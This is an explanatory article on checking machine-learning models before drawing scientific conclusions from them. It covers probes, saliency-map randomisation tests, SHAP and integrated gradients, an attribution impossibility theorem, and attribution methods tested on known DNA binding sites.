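# Checking Learned Models Before Drawing Scientific Conclusions from Them: Inspecting Representations and Explaining Single Predictions

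## What is checked before a model is used as scientific evidence

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer adjusts until its outputs match a set of examples. Scientists train such models on mathematical objects and on measurements of cells, tissue, DNA or glaciers, mostly to make predictions. Many then examine the trained model to learn something new about the subject itself, which is called interpretability or explainability. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) lists the genomic subtypes of breast cancer among the earliest discoveries made this way. Researchers found them by grouping tumours according to gene activity, and the subtypes led to new ways of diagnosing and treating the disease. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) mentions a more recent case, in which researchers studied how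 a language model represented Facebook posts and identified boredom as a risk factor for suicidal thoughts.

Rowan and Doostan (2025) write in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* that a scientist wants to know why a loaded column buckles. Even a model that predicts the buckling very accurately may not explain it.

The parameters of older kinds of model often answer part of a scientific question directly. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using the marks of Portuguese pupils, on a scale from 0 to 20. A straight-line model predicts a mark of 10.46 in mathematics for a pupil with average marks in Portuguese, and 0.77 more for every extra point in Portuguese, so both numbers describe something about pupils. A small neural network that also receives age, parents'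 education and other attributes cuts the average squared error on new pupils from 16.0 to 8.9, but its internal weights don't correspond to anything about pupils or their schooling. Learning about pupils from the network therefore requires a further method for interpreting it, and that method can give wrong results even when the network predicts well.

### Reading a whole dataset and reading one prediction

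In an invented example, a botanist trains a model to tell from a photograph whether a leaf is diseased. The model turns each photograph into a list of several hundred numbers, called its representation or embedding, and computes its answer from that list. Two leaves that the model treats as alike, say because both have brown spots, get similar lists and are said to lie close together.

Clustering groups photographs whose lists are similar. The botanist might find that the diseased leaves fall into two groups, and suspect two infections. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something else from the lists, such as the plant's species, which was not used in the original training. If the probe succeeds on new leaves, the lists contain information about species. Clustering and probing are forms of global inspection, which examines how a model represents or treats a whole dataset.

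A local explanation accounts for one prediction. It usually consists of attributions, which are scores for each part of the input. For example, if a model classes a leaf as diseased, the pixels of a brown spot might get high scores and the background pixels low ones.

Calderon and Reichart match these methods to different readers. A physician needs an explanation for one patient, and a scientist usually wants the general pattern. But a scientist needs both kinds of method, because each misses things that the other can show. Suppose half of the leaf photographs came from a camera with a slight green tint. The tint covers every pixel, so an attribution map has no particular region to highlight, but clustering all the photographs may separate them by camera. Or suppose a dozen diseased leaves among ten thousand photographs carry a paper tag, and the model relies on the tag. Those dozen photographs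 may not form a visible group, but the attributions for any one of them could pick out the tag.

Averaging many local explanations does not always fix this. If yellowing counts towards disease in one species and against it in another, its positive and negative scores can average to nearly zero even though yellowing matters for every leaf. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) proved more generally that a set of properties one would reasonably want from local and global importance scores together cannot all hold at once.

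### Four questions

Between a pattern in a model and a claim about leaves, or cells, stand four separate questions.

1. Does the model predict well on data it has not seen?
2. Does the explanation match what the model computes?
3. Does the finding agree with independent evidence?
4. Does the finding still predict when someone tests it alone?

The first property is usually called reliability, and its checks are the best developed. Researchers hold back part of the data, train the model on the rest and score it on the part they held back. The score is misleading if the model had access to information about the test cases during training, for instance because one photograph of a leaf was in the training data and another of the same leaf was in the test data. This common error is called leakage, and AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares it to teaching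 to the test. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list last updated in May 2024, includes 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

A valid test score does not show how a model arrives at its answers. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites models that predict the paths of planets accurately, although researchers who probed them found that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

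Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) calls this descriptive accuracy and distinguishes it from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models that explain their own answers, offers a practical test of whether a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the brown spot determined the model's answer for a leaf, an observer who knows this should be able to predict what the model will do when someone paints the spot green.

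Plausibility, the agreement of an explanation with what experts already believe, is a poor substitute for faithfulness to the model. Allen and colleagues note that most proposals for judging interpretations rely on human evaluation. But if a model uses a cue that no expert would think of, a faithful explanation of the model will look wrong. Expert agreement also cannot confirm a discovery, because a discovery goes beyond what experts already believe.

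Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat a mechanism found inside a model as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test without relying on the same analysis and, where possible, without the model. For example, the botanist could culture the fungus from leaves in both clusters. Sometimes researchers already have an independent record of the right answer, called a ground truth, and can score explanations against it. A low score can mean either that the explanation misreports the model or that it correctly reports a model that uses the wrong cue. More reliable and faithful explanations still need outside evidence because, as Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, neither reliability nor faithfulness measures whether the model works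 as the phenomenon does.

The fourth check is revalidation, which repeats the original task using only the finding. If an explanation singles out five genes among thousands, Allen and colleagues suggest training a new model on those five alone and scoring it on held-out data. For clusters, they describe training a classifier to recognise the clusters found in one half of the data, then comparing its predictions on the other half with a fresh clustering of that half. This test is useful because K-means, a standard clustering method, returns as many groups as the user requests even if the data contain none. A model with five genes will often predict worse than one with all of them, and Allen and colleagues know of no general rule for how much worse is acceptable.

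The finding may also change with the training data. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, repeated common analyses 100 times on randomly altered versions of public datasets, all tables of numbers. The rankings of important features were frequently unstable, and less stable than the predictions. More accurate models did not reliably give more stable rankings, and different methods often ranked the features of the same data differently. In one set of DNA measurements, only one method gave rankings that overlapped across repetitions by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while every other method stayed below 0.3. Instability is a stronger reason to distrust a finding than stability is to trust it, because a badly chosen model can make the same mistake every time.

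### "Verification" and "validation"

Engineers and physicists who simulate physical systems call such checks verification and validation. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, explain verification as "solving the equations correctly" and validation as "solving the correct equations". Their example is a model of a glacier in Greenland. To verify the program, its builders run it on problems with known solutions and look for errors in the code or the numerical method. To validate it, they adjust the model to the measured speed of the ice surface, then test whether it predicts a different measurement that they kept aside, the rate at which the ice's grounding line has moved. Whether the agreement is good enough depends on the model's purpose.

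The term "verification" fits learned models badly because a neural network trained on photographs, for example, has no governing equations to solve. Jakeman and colleagues report that one part of verifying such a model currently consists of scoring it on held-out data. They consider this insufficient because a single score does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model.

Machine-learning papers also use "validation" in several other senses. Cross-validation estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly splitting the data, so it tests the model on data like those it was trained on. Jakeman and colleagues warn against confusing it with validation in their sense. Allen and colleagues use "model validation" to mean checking whether a model makes sense given prior knowledge, which is close to plausibility. Elsewhere they say that an interpretation "validates" if it generalises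 to new, similar data. "Reliability" also has more than one meaning. Oh and Jin use it to describe a model's predictions, while Gan and colleagues use it for how well an interpretation matches the truth. Saying that researchers "validated" a finding therefore means little unless the reader knows what they compared with what.

### Information that is present but not used

A successful probe shows that a representation contains some information, but not that the model relies on it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still distinguished past from present tense in the models' representations of new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.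 Probe accuracy was about the same for models trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs.

Much of this information came from word representations that had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word representations instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 percent, still above chance. They then built an artificial task in which a model had to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

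A model can contain information that it does not use. Ordinary training corrects wrong answers but is not designed to remove surplus information, so traces of the input can survive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes "leftover" information from earlier processing, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the gap between available and causally used information as well established. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding in humans, from a study in which researchers could read the category of a seen object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

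Testing whether a model uses the information requires removing or changing it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Disabling a part of the model for this purpose is called ablation. Hu and colleagues point out that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a disabled one, so a small effect does not prove that the model was not using that part.

For some scientific purposes, it is enough to show that information is present in a model's representation, whether or not the model uses it. The leaf model computes its lists of numbers from the photographs alone, so if a probe can recover the species of new plants from those lists, something in the photographs must correlate with species. That may interest a botanist regardless of how the model diagnoses disease. However, if each species grew in its own kind of pot, the probe may be detecting the pot rather than any feature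 of the plant.

### One dataset, three correct explanations

Even a perfect explanation of a perfect predictor may not answer the scientific question. Suppose a biologist measures the activity of two genes, x1 and x2, to predict a cell's growth rate, y. In the training data, x1, x2 and y are equal in every cell. Three simple models fit these data without error.

| Model's prediction | Error when x1 = x2 | Correct explanation | Prediction when x1 = 3 and x2 = 1 |
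|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | All the credit to x1 | 3 |
| x2 | 0 | All the credit to x2 | 1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0 | Half the credit to each | 2 |

Each explanation is faithful to its own model. Held-out cells from the same source do not distinguish the three models, because x1 equals x2 in those cells too and all three again score perfectly. Revalidation on such cells does not help either, because a model with x1 alone and a model with x2 alone both predict perfectly. Independent evidence is still needed to establish which of the two genes growth actually follows.

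The biologist could test the three models on cells in which the two genes differ. If a cell with x1 at 3 and x2 at 1 grows at rate 3, the second and third models are wrong, and if it grows at rate 7, all three are. A better test is an experiment in which the biologist silences each gene in turn, holds the other at its original level, and sees whether growth changes. This also guards against an unmeasured third factor. If such a factor drives both x1 and growth, and neither gene affects growth, then silencing either gene will leave growth unchanged.

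Harel and colleagues describe applying lasso and ridge regression, two common ways of fitting a weighted sum, to two identical features. Both give the same predictions, but lasso assigns all the importance to one feature and ridge divides it equally. This difference doesn't matter if the features are a person's height in centimetres and in inches, because no new data could ever separate them. It can matter if the features are two genes, because new data might separate them.

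Features in real data are more often correlated than identical, and importance scores can be more misleading for correlated features than for identical ones. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports simulations with random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. With some patterns of correlation, features that had no effect on the outcome received the highest scores.

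An explanation can mislead a researcher about causes even when the features vary separately. In an example from Harel and colleagues, smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, while doctors recommend gum for earache. A researcher who has no data on smoking trains a model to predict cancer from gum and earache. Earache has nothing to do with cancer, but a gum-chewer without earache is more likely to be a smoker than one with it, so including earache improves the model's predictions. An explanation that gives earache some importance is therefore correct about the model. Collecting the same data on more patients would only confirm this, so the researcher needs to find out who smokes.

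## Saliency maps tested on networks with random weights

Anyone can check the explanations in the two-gene example, because each model is a one-line formula. With a neural network, a researcher needs a way to check the attribution method itself. For photographs, the attributions form a picture called a saliency map. In 2018, researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, drew the maps again, and found that some hardly changed.

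### Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For a model f and an input x, feature i gets the score ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. If f is a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights.

Gradients can mislead where a function levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a network with a single input. ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

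Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

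SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine revealing the features of an input one at a time and noting how much each one moves the expected prediction. The size of the move depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders. With M features, and v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, the score of feature i is

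φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. These scores are complete too, and add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by replacing patches of a photograph with the average of the neighbouring pixels. It runs the model f on the copies and fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum, to the results. The fit minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between f and g on the copies, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complexity in g. The weights in g become the attributions. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME returns Shapley values for one particular choice of L, π and Ω, but not for the choices it normally uses.

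These methods can disagree even when computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of 0 for both features and an input of x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. Integrated gradients give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, while the Shapley method gives each of them 1/2. The researchers concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They had also hoped to show that only integrated gradients satisfy a short list of desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the result with different sets of properties. A researcher who does not need those properties still has no mathematical reason to choose the method.

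### Random weights and shuffled labels

Nobody has a record of which pixels a network uses, so Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the maps each method produced for a trained network with those it produced after the network's weights were randomized. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones.

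The methods tested included several variants of the gradient. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the ReLUs, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heat map by the guided backpropagation map. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

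"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran its main test on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. It randomised the network's weights in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even after all the weights had been randomised.

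Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after many stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The formula helps explain the similarity because it multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also traced the similarity to this multiplication, and found that the conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

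The other test trained networks on shuffled labels instead of randomising their weights. The networks memorised the labels of more than 95 percent of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

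Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs no model or training data. They also show how a network could produce edges without having learned anything. In a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which ReLUs around it are active. That pattern is the same across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the gradient map shows edges even when the filter is random.

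A map that is the same for a trained and a random network cannot show what the network learned in training. If the leaf model relies on a paper tag, a botanist could not discover this from an edge map, because the tag's edges would appear whether or not the model used them. The map also could not support a claim about how leaves relate to disease, since it would look the same if the diagnoses had been shuffled. It may still help show what the architecture does to an image. But a researcher who judges by eye will tend to accept an outlined bird as an explanation of the answer "bird", because it looks sensible.

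### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the comparison between trained and random networks. When an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a trained network should attend to the digit, and a random network may respond to it because nothing else is there. The two networks' maps can then match even if the saliency method works.

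They designed tasks with a known correct map, which should differ from the map for a random network. In one task, two photographs were placed together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the two photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the model, at least on some tasks.

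Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the maps are compared. A common measure of image similarity is lowest when two maps are unrelated, so a method that returned pure noise would score very well. Gradients in ReLU networks are often noisy, which may inflate their scores. They also point out that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake surface, randomising the layers above cannot make that patch relevant. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip layers, the outputs before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar.

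They then ran a different test, replacing the highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measuring how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which some of the same researchers had devised, also tends to do badly under randomisation.

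These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they are weaker defences of the maps that failed. The argument about intact lower layers does not apply to a fully randomised network, where guided backpropagation maps also barely changed. An edge map might also do well in the blurring test, because blurring a patch removes its edges. Both sets of critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect. The practical course for a scientist is to run the test on the network and images being studied. If the map barely changes, it is no evidence of what that network learned, even if the same method works well on images of espressos and baboons.

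### The random network as a control

Researchers still use the 2018 tests, but with more modest aims. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the critics and treats randomisation as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task. The dispute about signs also continues. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the layer-by-layer test on newer architectures, and one of its two measures ignores signs, as some of the 2018 comparisons did.

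Recent results also show that the outcome depends heavily on the network. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a model that recognises crop diseases, using 40 apple images. When the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.39, where 1 would mean an unchanged order of pixels. For SmoothGrad it was 0.75, rising to 0.81 when the next block was also randomised, then falling to between 0.20 and 0.32 once earlier blocks were random. SmoothGrad did well in the shuffled-label test in 2018 but partly failed here, and *FedXCrop* warns against relying too heavily on how well its maps seem to locate the diseased spots.

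A random network can also show how much of a good score comes from training. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes. In one of them, disturbing the stop with the highest attribution changed the network's decision in 47 percent of steps after training and in 27 percent with random weights. In a graph-based network, the figures were 49 and 12 percent. The trained networks have nearly equal scores, but much more of the first network's score comes from its architecture.

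*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making this comparison routine. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis identified brain regions as responding to human emotions. The paper finds similar artefacts in a language model with random weights, where a probe predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. It recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and reporting only effects that exceed those found there. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

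The problem extends to global inspection. Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, drew saliency maps for embeddings instead of predictions and confirmed that the maps from some common methods do not depend on the network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers commonly have a language model describe each feature, then score the description by whether it helps pick out the words that activate the feature. In language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, these scores were often similar for trained and random weights.

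Features in random networks tended to respond to a single word or word fragment at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. A high average score therefore does not show that the network learned the features in training, but a measure chosen to detect abstract features might.

### An impossibility theorem

A method may pass every randomisation test and still give scores that don't answer the question a researcher has in mind. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proved this for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

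The theorem is about a model's behaviour close to one input. Would the output rise or fall if feature j increased a little? Does the output depend on feature j there at all? It makes these assumptions:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline, which may be one input or a whole dataset.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
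- **A rich model class.** The class contains functions that behave in either of the ways in question near x and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

The feature must also be able to vary continuously around x, and the baseline must include values of it outside the neighbourhood in question.

For any rule that answers the question from the attributions alone, specificity is the lowest chance of being right across all models that rise, and sensitivity is the lowest chance of being right across all models that fall. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity for every such rule. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both, which already reaches this limit.

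An example with a single feature shows why. All three models below output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2.

| Model | Score from any complete method | Gradient at x = 2 | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 1/2 | Output rises |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | No change |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 1 | −1 | Output falls |

Completeness requires the score to be f(2) − f(0), which is 1 in every row, so nobody can identify the row from the score. The general proof keeps the function's behaviour near x fixed and changes the function far from x to give the score any desired value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the class includes models that use only one of them.

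The second row repeats the saturation example. The gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change at x = 2, although it looked like a failure in that example. Integrated gradients correctly describe the whole move from 0 to 2. Neither number can replace the other, and a positive score doesn't guarantee that raising a feature will raise the output.

A worst-case bound might matter little if trained networks never came close to the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the true slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time under the conditions they set. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying whether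 to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The poor image results are less damaging because each test concerned a single pixel, and scientists usually care about larger regions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the specific question directly on the model. To find out whether a feature matters near x, the researcher changes it at random many times and observes the output. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, then n trials detect a sensitive feature with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, where δ is the range of the changes and ε is the smallest effect of interest. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a probability of about 92 percent, and there are never false positives. The number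 of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability over 90 percent takes about 20,000 trials. That is feasible for many models, but the researcher has to suspect the watermark first, and an attribution map may still be a reasonable way to form that suspicion.

Later work has mostly strengthened the case against treating completeness as a guarantee. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects models for which exactly computed SHAP scores are nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method with neither property. The theorem's proof of failure therefore doesn't apply to it,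 but whether the method answers a given question still has to be tested.

### Inputs that never occur

SHAP uses the model's expected prediction when some features are unknown. Most models cannot accept missing values, so these must be filled in. Lundberg and Lee define the expectation over inputs that agree with the known features, but they allow features to be treated as independent to simplify the computation. The missing values then come from other examples in the data, whether or not they are consistent with the known features.

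In the two-gene example, x1 and x2 are equal in every cell. To score a cell where both are 3, SHAP with this shortcut may combine x1 = 3 with x2 = 1 from another cell. No such cell exists in the data, so training did not determine what the model should output for it. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that such combinations might distort the scores.

Suppose the average activity of both genes is 1. The models x1 and 6x1 − 5x2 make identical, perfect predictions on every real cell. Each entry in the table gives the SHAP scores of x1 and x2 for the cell where both are 3.

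| Model | Gaps filled from any cell | Gaps filled only from matching cells |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 6x1 − 5x2 | 12 and −10 | 1 and 1 |

Filling from any cell is called interventional SHAP. It describes each formula accurately, but a biologist could take the −10 to mean that the second gene strongly suppresses growth, when the −10 comes entirely from cells that do not occur. Filling from matching cells, called conditional SHAP, avoids such cells but gives x2 half the credit even in a model that ignores x2.

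*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that the interventional version of SHAP evaluates unrealistic combinations of feature values whenever groups of features depend on one another. It also tests the conditional version's weakness on malware detectors. As redundant features were added to the data, the credit given to the features the detectors used fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for m interchangeable features, while the detectors' predictions stayed the same. Users may not notice either problem. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts found clearest draws every missing feature separately, which produces even more impossible combinations.

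LIME has a similar problem because its altered copies may not resemble anything in the training data. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods assume a model treats synthetic inputs as it treats real ones, and reports that the methods sometimes lead to incorrect scientific hypotheses. The paper's alternative measures how well each feature predicts the model's output on real data, without new queries to the model. This avoids impossible cells, but it cannot show which of the two equal genes a model uses.

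*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked core argument, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order). If one accurate model relies mainly on x1 and another on the correlated feature x2, a faithful ranking must reverse their order between the models, which makes it unstable. The paper proposes averaging the attributions of many separately trained models, which gives correlated features similar credit and leaves their order undecided.

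*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) scores groups of features instead of single ones. Scoring the two genes as a group removes the disagreement, because their scores add up to 2 in every entry of the table above.

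## Five attribution methods tested on known DNA binding sites

Experiments show roughly where certain proteins attach to DNA, which gives researchers a rough guide to the letters a model should use when predicting this attachment. Most photographs have no comparable guide to which pixels a model should use. If a model predicts attachment accurately, researchers can check whether its attributions fall on the known sites. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, did this with five attribution methods and three models. The methods often ranked the letters of the same DNA sequence differently, and for two of the five proteins they almost never picked out the known sites.

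### Transcription factors and their binding sites

DNA is a long sequence of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Transcription factors are proteins that control the activity of genes by binding to stretches of DNA about ten letters long. Each factor prefers a particular pattern, called a motif, but tolerates some variation. GATA1, for instance, binds to both GATAA and GATTA.

ChIP-seq, the usual experiment for locating a factor, produces "peaks", regions of a few hundred letters where the factor seems to have been present. Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues (2021), in *UniBind*, explain that some peaks are noise and that others arise because the factor attached to a second protein bound to the DNA. Their database, UniBind, narrows each peak down to a likely site, a stretch that matches the factor's motif well and lies close to the peak's summit, where the experimental signal is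 strongest.

These sites are partly predictions, although Zhou and colleagues call them experimentally validated and used them as ground truth. The predictions are probably good, since Riudavets Puig and colleagues found that the sites are more evolutionarily conserved than those predicted from motifs alone. But UniBind cannot include a site that doesn't resemble the known motif. If a model relies on the binding site of a helper protein, an attribution that correctly highlights that site will count as an error.

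Zhou and colleagues chose their five factors to provide different kinds of tests. They expected CTCF and MAX to be easy, because both have long and distinctive motifs. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model might recognise these regions by their mix of letters and ignore the motif. GATA1's motif is hard to locate precisely because it varies and has only about six letters.

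Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three DNA foundation models: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). They trained each model to distinguish bound sequences, taken from ChIP-seq peaks, from unbound sequences elsewhere in the genome. They used about 289,000 sequences for training and 11,500 for testing, and reserved chromosome 9 for the test set to prevent leakage. NTv3 classified 85 to 95 percent of the test sequences correctly, depending on the transcription factor. DNABERT-2 classified only 58.7 percent correctly for MAX, so even a perfect explanation of that model might reveal little about where MAX binds.

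### DeepLIFT, in-silico mutagenesis and the categorical Jacobian

The five attribution methods included integrated gradients and LIME. The simplest of the other three is in-silico mutagenesis, a computer version of a laboratory experiment. It replaces each letter of the sequence in turn with each of the three alternatives and records how much the model's prediction changes. A 200-letter sequence therefore requires 600 new predictions.

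In-silico mutagenesis can miss a feature that has a substitute. Take a model that predicts binding if a sequence contains at least one copy of a motif:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

Here i₁ and i₂ are 1 if the first and second copies are present and 0 if they are absent. With both copies present, y is 1. Destroying only one copy leaves y at 1, so in-silico mutagenesis gives each copy a score of 0. The gradient is also 0.

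In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use this function to motivate their method, DeepLIFT. Like integrated gradients, DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference and divides the difference in output among the features. It works backwards through the network, and at each ReLU it replaces the gradient with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input.

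In the example, suppose the reference is a sequence with neither copy. Moving from the reference to the actual sequence lowers the sum inside the ReLU by 2, from 1 to −1, and lowers the ReLU's output by 1, from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output's change to the sum's change is 1/2. Each copy contributed −1 to the sum, so each contributes −1/2 to the ReLU's output and +1/2 to y. The two scores add up to 1, the full difference between the predictions.

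DNA has no obvious reference equivalent to a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results by using the average frequencies of the four letters, or by averaging over shuffled copies of the sequence. The choice of reference can affect whether an explanation reveals that a model relies on base composition, the proportions of the four letters. If a model only counts Gs and Cs, its prediction is the same for the sequence and every shuffled copy, so there is no difference to explain. With average frequencies as the reference, the Gs and Cs of an SP1 sequence would receive credit.

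The categorical Jacobian comes from research on proteins. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, studied models that learn by filling in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. They replaced the amino acid at each position with every possible amino acid and recorded how the model's predictions changed at every position. For a sequence of length L and an alphabet of A letters, this gives a table of L × A × L × A numbers. Large entries indicate pairs of positions that depend on each other, and they used these to predict which parts of a folded protein touch. Among the highest-ranked pairs that were far apart in the sequence, 80 percent were correct on average, compared with 67 percent for a simpler statistical model.

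Zhou and colleagues turned this table of pairs into one score per letter by averaging the size of each position's entries over all its partners. This score measures how strongly a letter affects the model's predictions of other letters, which may have little to do with the binding prediction. The method may also suit proteins better than other molecules. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that it was noisy on models of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA.

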